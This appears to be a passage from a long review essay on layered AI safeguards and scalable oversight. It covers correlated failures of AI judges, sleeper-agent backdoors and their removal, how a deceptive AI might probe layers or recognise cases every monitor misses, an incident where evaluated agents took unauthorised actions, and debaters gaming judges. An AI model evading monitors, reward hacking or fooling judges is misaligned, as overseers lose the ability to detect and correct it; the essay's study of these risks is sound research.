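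Kohli's effective votes apply to a panel, which fails when most of its members are wrong. Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers apply to a stack in which any layer can block an action, so the stack fails only when every layer misses a harmful one. Weak judges can outvote good ones on a panel, but they can't cancel another judge's block in a stack. The nine judges might therefore be more useful as a stack, though this would also raise more false alarms.

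Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. Asking all three models added little beyond asking one.

These studies identified shared mistakes using the correct answers, which developers often don't have. Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared mistakes without the correct answers by asking two models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they must have made the same mistake.

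The share of such cases sets a minimum for the joint failure rate. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this method proved that at least 2 to 11 percent were false. It can't detect a shared failure when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. So it works worst on models trained to be consistent, whose shared mistakes produce few contradictions.

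### Hard cases or shared weaknesses?

The studies disagree about how much of the overlap comes from hard cases. Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in difficulty is enough to make layers fail together. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' extra joint misses to difficulty, depending on how it is measured, and concludes that the share can't be determined from the data. Alotaibi and Ahmed obtained 71 percent on one model and 34 percent on another. For Kohli's main set of questions, difficulty explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall, or 14 percent with a finer measure.

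One likely reason is that they define difficulty differently. Yang counted a case as hard if other layers missed it, and Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a request as hard if the unprotected model often failed on it. Both measures depend on how AI systems or safeguards behave, so a weakness that all language models share would count as difficulty. Kohli instead used disagreement among people, which wouldn't pick up such a weakness. Kohli's low figure suggests that the questions the models got wrong together were often not the ones people found ambiguous.

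A developer's next step depends on why a case is hard. If the necessary information is missing, as in the medical records, every layer needs access to it. If the case is hard only for language models, a layer that isn't a language model may catch it. Yang's rules are the best evidence for this, but they are only one set, and Yang didn't test other mechanisms, such as strict limits on an agent's permissions.

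### Training methods and a planted behaviour

Dung and Mai cite the best-known test of several training methods on one problem, an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Hubinger's team trained language models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared in the input. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger better, so that it seemed safe in evaluations but still had the hidden behaviour.

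The three methods may have failed for the same reason. Each corrects behaviour that shows up during training, but the behaviour they were meant to remove appeared only when the trigger was present. If so, more training with these or similar methods would probably not have helped much.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a later, more successful method designed for such behaviours. Developers first train the model to respond harmlessly to a new trigger that they choose, in the hope of displacing the unknown one. They then train it to forget the new trigger too. Over 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56 percent of the planted behaviours, and the second removed almost all the rest.

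Planted behaviours were harder to remove from models that had several. When the researchers planted up to four in one model, the first step erased only about 36 percent of them. Even so, removing behaviours whose triggers they knew, one per model, also removed 52 of the 60 others planted in the same models. These results show that a second training step can remove planted behaviours that the first leaves in place. But a goal that a model develops during ordinary training might not be tied to a trigger that another trigger could displace.

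### What nobody has measured

Most of these studies measure filters, judges and probes, which check what a model does or says, rather than methods for giving a model good goals, such as RLHF, AI feedback and debate. For those methods, the best available comparison is still Dung and Mai's table, which is based on argument rather than measurement. We can't assume that two training methods fail together as often as two AI judges do, even if both methods use AI judges.

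*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* raises the same question about methods that developers apply after the main training. Separate teams develop methods to make models less harmful, less dishonest or less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects, and a developer would want to use them all at once. Their combined benefit depends on how much their effects overlap. The paper cites the discouraging case of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as an addition to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

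Overlapping failures are harder to measure for training methods than for filters. Researchers can test two filters separately on the same prompt, but when they apply two training methods to one model, its mistakes don't show which method failed. They would have to train a separate copy of the model with each method and a third with both, then compare the cases in which each copy fails. To study deceptive alignment this way, they would also need deceptive models. If they trained the models to be deceptive, the results might not apply to deception that arises in ordinary training.

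## Does layering help against an AI that looks for gaps?

Most of these measurements used cases that weren't chosen to get past every layer at once. Yang found that the misses of rules and judges were nearly unrelated, but acknowledges that no attacker was adapting to the rules and judges in that test. A deceptive AI might study its safeguards and wait for a case that all of them miss.

### An adversary that picks its cases

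Risk analysts have had a similar argument about terrorism. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to assessing terrorists with methods engineers developed for machines. Unlike a valve, terrorists can gather information and compare several attacks before deciding what to do.

OscarD makes much the same objection to defense in depth. An intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each. Above some level of ability, it can get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD gives the example of government hackers who can exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. Consumer firewalls and antivirus programs won't stop them, however many the defender installs, so one highly secure layer would be better. Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's post, compared weak layers to six children lined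 up to stop a tank. One reader of Dung and Mai's analysis went further and argued that correlations between failure modes don't matter at all, because an intelligent adversary can make unrelated failures happen together.

The tank gets through because the outcome depends on strength and not on luck. Suppose that layer $i$ stops every adversary with a capability below $s_i$ and no adversary above it. A stack of $n$ layers then stops adversaries with a capability below

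$$\max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

so it is exactly as strong as its strongest layer, and adding weaker ones achieves nothing. The product rule assumes the opposite, that each layer has its own separate chance of stopping the same adversary. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. A burglar who can pick most locks may still get stuck at the third door, so correlations do matter for an adversary that isn't far stronger than the layers.

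*Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends the use of probability in security and shows that some basic results about redundancy carry over from reliability engineering. This is compatible with Brown and Cox's warning if we are careful about which cases the probabilities describe. The formula for two layers still holds when an adversary picks the cases, but the failure rates and the correlation must then be the ones for those cases, and they may be far worse than the averages for ordinary use.

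OscarD thinks layers could still be very useful if their failures were less correlated, even if each had only a small chance of stopping an attack. To show that a superintelligence is aligned, OscarD would much prefer one strong argument with steps that are easy to check to many vaguer ones, but admits that strong arguments like that are hard to find and may contain unnoticed flaws.

### No safe state to return to

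Charlie Steiner's objection to *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* applies even if the AI doesn't look for gaps. The Swiss cheese model starts with a system that works unless something interrupts it, such as an operation that would otherwise go well, and adds layers to block the interruptions. Steiner says that a misaligned AI is not an aligned AI plus some disturbances. Friendliness was never its normal state, so it would still be misaligned even if developers prevented every accident.

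Steiner therefore compares layering to building a fusion reactor out of features from twenty failed designs. A feature improves a reactor only in the context its designers planned for. Some of the features were probably bad ideas and could cancel out the benefits of the good ones. Others would conflict, for example if one needed outside resources and another sealed the reactor off. Some combinations might help, but finding them requires thinking about what produces fusion and setting the parameters accordingly.

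DragonGod replied that Steiner had overlooked one of two approaches to safety, aiming and safeguarding. Aiming means giving an AI goals that fully informed people would be happy for it to pursue, as RLHF and other ways of teaching values are meant to do. Safeguarding uses methods such as impact penalties and boxing, which don't depend on getting those goals exactly right. DragonGod recommends stacking only for safeguarding, thinks the aiming problem probably has a fairly simple solution, and calls Nardo's larger hypothesis a distraction.

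This distinction answers much of the objection. Fusion is hard to produce, and twenty reactors that don't work won't add up to one that does. A safeguard only has to keep something from happening, so imperfect safeguards can still help when combined. But Steiner's point still applies to the useful work developers want from the AI, because no number of safeguards will make an AI with the wrong goals aim to do that work well.

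*Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on the online alignment reference Arbital, makes a finer distinction. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right thing. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in areas where its developers haven't finished aligning it. Opposing it means trying to stop it from doing wrong, on the assumption that it would if it could. If someone suddenly connected a limited AI to the internet, it wouldn't use the connection, but an AI that its developers only opposed would, so they have to make sure it never gets connected.

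DragonGod's safeguards include impact penalties, which are meant to limit an AI, and boxing, which opposes it. The adversary objection applies mainly to safeguards that oppose the AI, because a successfully limited AI isn't searching for a way out.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that developers should never run a program that searches for ways to hurt them. If they rely on the search finding nothing, their safety depends on people having thought of every option the search might cover. Arbital still recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet as a backup, just as a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, even though its operators don't expect a meltdown. If an AI did try to escape, its developers should be astonished and should look for the assumption that had failed.

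Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan doesn't meet this standard, because the company expects some AI agents to go rogue. But Arbital also describes putting the principle into practice as a major open problem. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, and if a developer removes that reason in one place, it tends to reappear in another. The principle is a good reason to prefer directing and limiting, but it doesn't help a developer who can't yet do either reliably.

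### What redundancy rests on in engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI once called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of smart people had ever made. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answers that those practices depend on knowledge nobody has about advanced AI. Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, with colleagues who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument that had to work inside the sun's corona.

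Those engineers knew exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered, and what heat, vibration or sabotage it would have to withstand. They also had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its components. Their tests produced many measurements to compare with the models, not just a pass or a fail, and any mismatch could reveal something the models had left out. The models also covered the probability and consequences of component failures, so the engineers knew what redundancy the device needed. An AI developer who adds a fifth safeguard because four seem too few is adding redundancy without that knowledge.

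Byrnes doubts that anyone could write a specification for AGI. Suppose a company wants an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable because it would do things that nobody had thought of, and nobody could specify those things in advance.

Byrnes argues that a list of things the AI must not do wouldn't be enough. A smart AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit, one item is enough ("Don't do bad things"), but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will do so.

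A commenter suggested a smaller goal, such as making a single model resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is extremely reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail in cold rain. Developers can safely test an AI only in conditions like those on the indoor track. Gradual progress doesn't solve this problem. Someone who fears that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere learns little of use by testing one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth.

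Another commenter thought that running many copies of an AI in a data center might provide redundancy. If 99.9 percent of the copies were aligned, the problem would be the familiar one of building a reliable system from unreliable parts. That works if a few copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights and training, so a flaw in either could affect them all.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees about how much understanding is necessary. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that people already keep corporations and complex software in line without fully understanding them, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. He wants AI systems to comply with detailed specifications as reliably as required, but says nobody knows how to achieve this yet. Aviation is a discouraging precedent because it became safer slowly. Commercial flights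 now have about one fatal accident in 16 million, but cutting deaths per passenger kilometre roughly a hundredfold took 50 years.

Byrnes and Barak therefore agree that the reliability doesn't exist today. Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for getting something right the first time. The solar instrument had to work on its first trip, and developers would also get only one attempt with the first AI systems able to seize power irreversibly.

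### Secrecy and limits on search

In *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), Millidge concedes the adversary objection's central point, that a powerful enough misaligned AI might break every layer at once, making their failures perfectly correlated. But Millidge thinks that in practice the AI would lack the information to do so. It wouldn't know exactly which defenses it faced, and if developers were careful, it couldn't find out without setting off an alarm.

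An AI's ignorance of the safeguards is a weak thing to rely on. Companies publish outlines of their safeguards, and models may well learn from that text. If models take over most of OpenAI's security work, as the company expects, they will know what the safeguards are.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for catching misalignment in early AGI, proposes testing its safeguards as a set. Researchers who know every safeguard would try to produce a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If they succeed, the safeguards aren't good enough. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

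Millidge's other, better argument is that constraints such as limits on computing power also weaken an AI's attack on the remaining layers. Nobody can expect defenses to withstand an AI that optimizes against them without limit, but a safety margin is enough against an AI with known limits. Such constraints lower the adversary's capability instead of raising any layer's strength $s_i$. They can work even if the AI knows all about them, but they also make the AI less useful.

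### The chance of success over many attempts

A stack that almost never fails can still fail if an AI gets enough attempts. Leong raised this doubt about Nardo's proposal too: when a system runs for long enough in enough different circumstances, some rare outcomes may be virtually guaranteed. If the joint failure rate is $P$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is:

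$$1 - (1-P)^N$$

With a joint failure rate of 0.001, 1,000 attempts succeed with a probability of 63 percent, and 10,000 attempts are almost certain to succeed.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the attempts that fail. Suppose instead that each blocked attempt has a probability $d$ of ending the process, because someone sees it and shuts the AI down. The AI succeeds on its first attempt with probability $P$. It gets another attempt only if the layers block the first one and nobody reacts, which has a probability of $(1-P)(1-d)$, and it is then back where it started. So the total probability of success, $S$, satisfies $S = P + (1-P)(1-d)S$, which gives:

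$$S = \frac{P}{1-(1-P)(1-d)}$$

If $d$ is 50 percent, $S$ is $0.001/0.5005$, or about 0.2 percent, however many attempts the AI plans. The table shows how $S$ changes with $d$ when the joint failure rate stays at 0.001.

| Chance that a blocked attempt ends the process | Success within 1,000 attempts | Success with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
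| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even poor detection helps a lot. Over 1,000 attempts, a 1 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt reduces the risk to about 9.1 percent, while another independent layer that blocks nine attempts in ten would reduce it to 9.5 percent. Over more attempts, the risk stays at 9.1 percent with detection but keeps rising towards certainty with only the extra layer.

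Barak argues on similar grounds that detection is more important than prevention. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that alarms, not locks, protect a house from burglars. An attacker needs to get past an AI system's refusals only once, but if the company also investigates suspicious requests, the attacker has to avoid detection every time. Monitors can also be more sensitive than filters, because a false alarm makes the company investigate but doesn't interrupt a harmless user. Barak is thinking mainly of people who misuse AI, but the argument also applies to an AI that makes repeated attempts of its own.

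Attackers benefit from repetition. The International AI Safety Report's second key update (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50 percent over ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7 percent of the time. A 50 percent chance of losing access after each blocked attempt would then cut the attackers' overall success rate from 50 percent to about 13 percent.

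### What an alarm can't do

An alarm is useful only if people change something after it goes off. If developers restarted the same AI under the same conditions after each shutdown, 500 restarts would bring the risk in the main example back to 63 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did better after its agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, then resumed most of the work. Detection ended the process in this case, but only after the agents had taken unauthorised actions.

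In Anthropic's plan, developers who find signs of misalignment look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. The model that finally passes may still be unsafe, a risk FAR.AI also saw in repeated inspections. Anthropic thinks it plausible that a full set of excellent safeguards could survive thousands of rounds, but says that with only two or three of them, a handful of rounds could cause a failure.

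Detection also limits how many attempts an AI gets, but it doesn't affect how good the first attempt is, and a very capable AI might need only one. In the earlier example, the same tenth of cases is hard for all ten layers, and the layers all fail together on 39 percent of those cases. If an AI could recognise the hard cases without testing them, it would succeed 56 percent of the time, even with a 50 percent chance of being shut down after each failure.

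The model can also overstate the risk, because repeated attempts needn't be independent. If 0.001 is the chance that the stack has any gap at all, an AI that fails once will keep failing, and 1,000 attempts leave the risk at 0.1 percent. A developer who estimates a joint failure rate needs to know whether it is the chance that any one attempt succeeds or the chance that a gap exists.

The chance of noticing an attempt may also be falling. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many are weakening in frontier models, some faster than they expected.

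### How long the layers have to hold

Critics and defenders of stacking disagree less about superintelligence than they seem to. Millidge says layers won't stop an AI that has improved itself to superintelligence, but hopes they can keep near-term systems from reaching that level uncontrolled. Anthropic limits its plan to AI at roughly the level of human experts, and expects that about six safeguards could be built so that no such model could evade all of them. An AI much better than people at reasoning about safety might find ways around them that human testers would miss.

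The dispute is more about what happens before that point. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that alignment needn't be perfect, but that an AI which behaves well 95 percent of the time could still cause a catastrophe. In the book's scenario, the AI systems that cause one aren't far beyond human ability. If that is realistic, the range of AI ability in which layers are both necessary and sufficient may be narrow.

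Anthropic hopes that its safeguards will only have to hold temporarily. Once developers have human-level AI they can trust, it could do much of the research needed to align its successors. OscarD thinks getting weaker AI systems to do this work is probably the main reasonable plan, but worries that researchers will build small defensive layers because the central problem seems too hard to attempt.

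Barak doubts there will be a pause between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the use of powerful agents everywhere else. Companies will deploy AI more widely as it improves, so the layers would have to protect a growing number of systems while the research continued. Even if nothing else changes, the chance of failure grows over time. A stack with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 2 percent chance of failing within two years and an 18 percent chance within twenty.

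## What became of debate, amplification and other ways to supervise AI?

Developers who hope that AI systems will do the remaining alignment research will have to judge that research, even when it is too difficult for them. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people can't easily check. Researchers at OpenAI put forward the best-known proposals for solving it, debate and iterated amplification, in 2018. RLHF became the standard way to train AI instead, although Paul Christiano, who helped develop all three methods, had wanted it to support more ambitious schemes.

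### The original claim for debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Both see a question, state an answer and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In their example, a person asks where to go on vacation. One AI system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

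The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, a judge could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. To suggest how far, they replaced the human judge with a fast computer program $H$ and asked what questions $q$ it could settle. A judge who only checks a proposed answer $x$ can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some answer passes the check. If an opponent may reply with an objection $y$, the form becomes:

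$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

This means some answer survives every objection. With many more rounds of objections and replies, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes how to play perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex tasks.

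The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which two programs argued about images of handwritten digits by revealing single pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. But the programs could mislead the classifier only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas a debater who uses words can also make false statements.

### A flaw that nobody can find

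In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported what happened when people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters were evasive or changed what they meant halfway through. The researchers could fix these problems by changing the rules. For example, they could let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, who didn't know which part of the argument was later attacked. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

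Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, all necessary and one wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't just side with the debater who objects, because a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound argument with 1,000 steps.

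Barnes and Christiano's illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. An honest debater uses a quick test to show that it has prime factors. The dishonest one picks a number $X$ and claims that the number has no prime factors below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always say which one, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought debate could probably handle this case, because a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than the quick test. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and could find no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments.

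The PSPACE result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the mistake. Real AI systems may reach a conclusion through concepts that people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even a short computation by an AI can become impossibly long when the AI has to write it out in steps that a person can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic", and that a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. A judge could still rely on arguments that are fairly short, or that would survive several mistakes, but Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind.

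### Debating probabilities instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that an honest debater can win without finding the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If she can't find an error in Bob's probabilities, Bob wins.

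In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can give each step a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). Alice can't show that any one of his figures is unreasonable, so her obfuscated argument fails.

The drawback of the new rules is that an honest argument with 1,000 necessary steps may fail in the same way. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose that a claim about software rests on the majority result of five independent tests. Lowering each test's accuracy from 90 to 89 percent lowers the majority's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.9 percent. But this argument is stable only because the tests fail independently, the same assumption that makes a stack of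 safeguards look reliable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. They also prove that, even if the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator with comparable computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover. When no stable argument exists, the judge rejects a true claim but doesn't accept a false one. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because of how it defined stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected. It is still uncertain how many important questions have stable arguments.

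### Human judges

The proofs also assume that the judge gets the small final questions right. In the first experiments with people, short debates about a text the judge hadn't read didn't improve the judge's accuracy. In later ones, the debaters could quote from the hidden text, and debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the debaters knew nothing that the judge couldn't see, the results were mixed. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from showing the judge evidence rather than from exposing lies.

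In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts. In experiments with 507 people, AI systems argued about scientific developments that few of the judges knew much about. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The judges were choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, wasn't statistically significant.

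Using several judges helped more. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance.

Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

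The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen at random would probably work less well. But a debater trained to win would learn to choose the tricks that work. The result shows that a debater can win without telling the truth, and training rewards winning. It doesn't prove that liars have the advantage, because an honest debater can use the same tricks.

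### Training with debate

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments had tested it on models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it in training at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In their version, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model decides whether Alice's answer is correct. One model learns to play both roles.

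When they trained without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Her reward went on rising while the accuracy of her answers fell, which is what researchers call reward hacking. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap:

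$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two extra points matter less than the fact that accuracy didn't fall again. Developers would use this kind of training where they have no correct answers to check against, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs his criticisms became much longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept Bob from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved accuracy but the critic fooled the judge with spurious criticisms.

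*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it, though with only five pairs this pattern is still a hypothesis. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, at least for models that had already finished training, so a single criticism may be most of what a judge needs.

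These experiments reuse debate directly. Kenton and Elasky both cite the 2018 paper as the source of the method. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman says that his team's research on debate has "gradually grown as a fork" of earlier ideas, particularly the 2018 paper.

### One part of a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

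- Training has taught the agent to debate well.
- An agent that debates well is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest in use.
- The few errors it still makes can't cause a disaster.

Only the claim that good debating implies honesty comes directly from the theory of debate. An agent could undermine the training by never trying certain winning arguments, so that they are never reinforced. Buhl and her co-authors say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They would keep training the agent during use, with debates about its work, to keep it honest. To limit the harm from its errors, they would run it in a data center that has no outside connections and is reset regularly. They also expect good enough human judgments to be hard to get. Random errors in those judgments should average out during training, but systematic ones, such as the biases that Liu's team exploited, won't.

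Debate is a component of this argument rather than a separate layer of defense, because the argument fails if any of its four claims is false. Even if each claim independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four were. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. They suggest a form of defense in depth, in which it is combined with independent arguments, such as one based on evidence from the model's internals. The whole case might then be decent even if every argument in it has flaws.

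*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers use safety cases. They tend to write one to justify a system that already exists, whereas in established safety engineering people use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which sets out research to do before anyone builds the agent it describes.

### Iterated amplification

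Debate gives a judge two opponents, while amplification gives a person a team of assistants. In the method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe, a person divides a hard question into easier ones. Copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines their answers. The developers then train the AI to give the combined answer by itself, a step usually called distillation, and the improved AI becomes the assistant in the next round. If $H$ is the person and $X_t$ is the AI after $t$ rounds, then:

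$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_t)\big)$$

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can do alone. Then, as Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), it learns to imitate a person who has helpers, then a person whose helpers have helpers. If everyone asks five subquestions, four more rounds produce an AI that imitates a tree with 625 people in its bottom row. The hope was that the AI would match a team too large to assemble, without being given any goal except the one implicit in how the person divides questions and combines answers.

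The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Models trained with amplification learned to solve them almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. But the researchers wrote a program to divide the questions, and they acknowledged that the experiments therefore gave no evidence about whether people could divide up interesting real problems.

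The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a related assumption, that people can judge an argument correctly when each of them sees only a small piece of it. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut the claim. Each participant judged single steps without seeing the rest, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

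Accuracy was 55 percent when participants saw only the claim, 65 percent when they also saw quotations, and 69 percent when they saw subclaims as well. These figures come from only 49 claims, and Ought chose the scoring rules for each version after seeing the data. Under other rules, accuracy was as low as 55 percent even with subclaims. The participants disagreed widely, and Ought called the method "brittle in its current form". One difficulty was that a reviewer's opinion can depend on the effect of two whole paragraphs, which a short quotation can't convey.

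That experiment was too small to refute amplification, and its arguments had only a few steps. But amplification would need such judgments to work across enormous trees, and Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments were a problem for both amplification and debate. Amplification is also so expensive that Dung and Mai expect developers who won't pay a safety tax to reject it. Developers therefore had little reason to adopt the whole scheme, even though nobody had shown that it couldn't work.

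### The parts that others reused

The clearest case of direct reuse is a system that summarizes short passages of a book, then summarizes the summaries until it has covered the whole book. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) calls this approach "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", with the difference that the researchers fixed in advance how to divide the task. This made the method practical but avoided the question that the 2018 experiments had left open, since a book is easy to divide into parts, unlike a question about economic policy.

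Other researchers have trained models to write critiques that help people check a model's work. According to Elasky and colleagues, such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems. Larger models write better critiques, but their own work is also harder to criticise. William Saunders, who led a 2022 study of these critiques, had earlier worked on Ought's film-review experiment and built the web interface for Barnes and Christiano's debates. So the idea probably came directly from debate and amplification, although the fact that one researcher worked on both is weaker evidence than a statement like the one about books.

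The evidence that two other methods came from amplification is weaker still. Giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning resembles checking the answers to subquestions. In AI feedback, a model helps to judge other models, as it would in amplification, but it usually judges a whole answer rather than one small piece. These resemblances don't show that either method came from amplification, and people could easily have thought of both independently. The influence is clearer in the other direction, since Kenton's team added debate to AI feedback to repair it.

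### How human feedback became the standard

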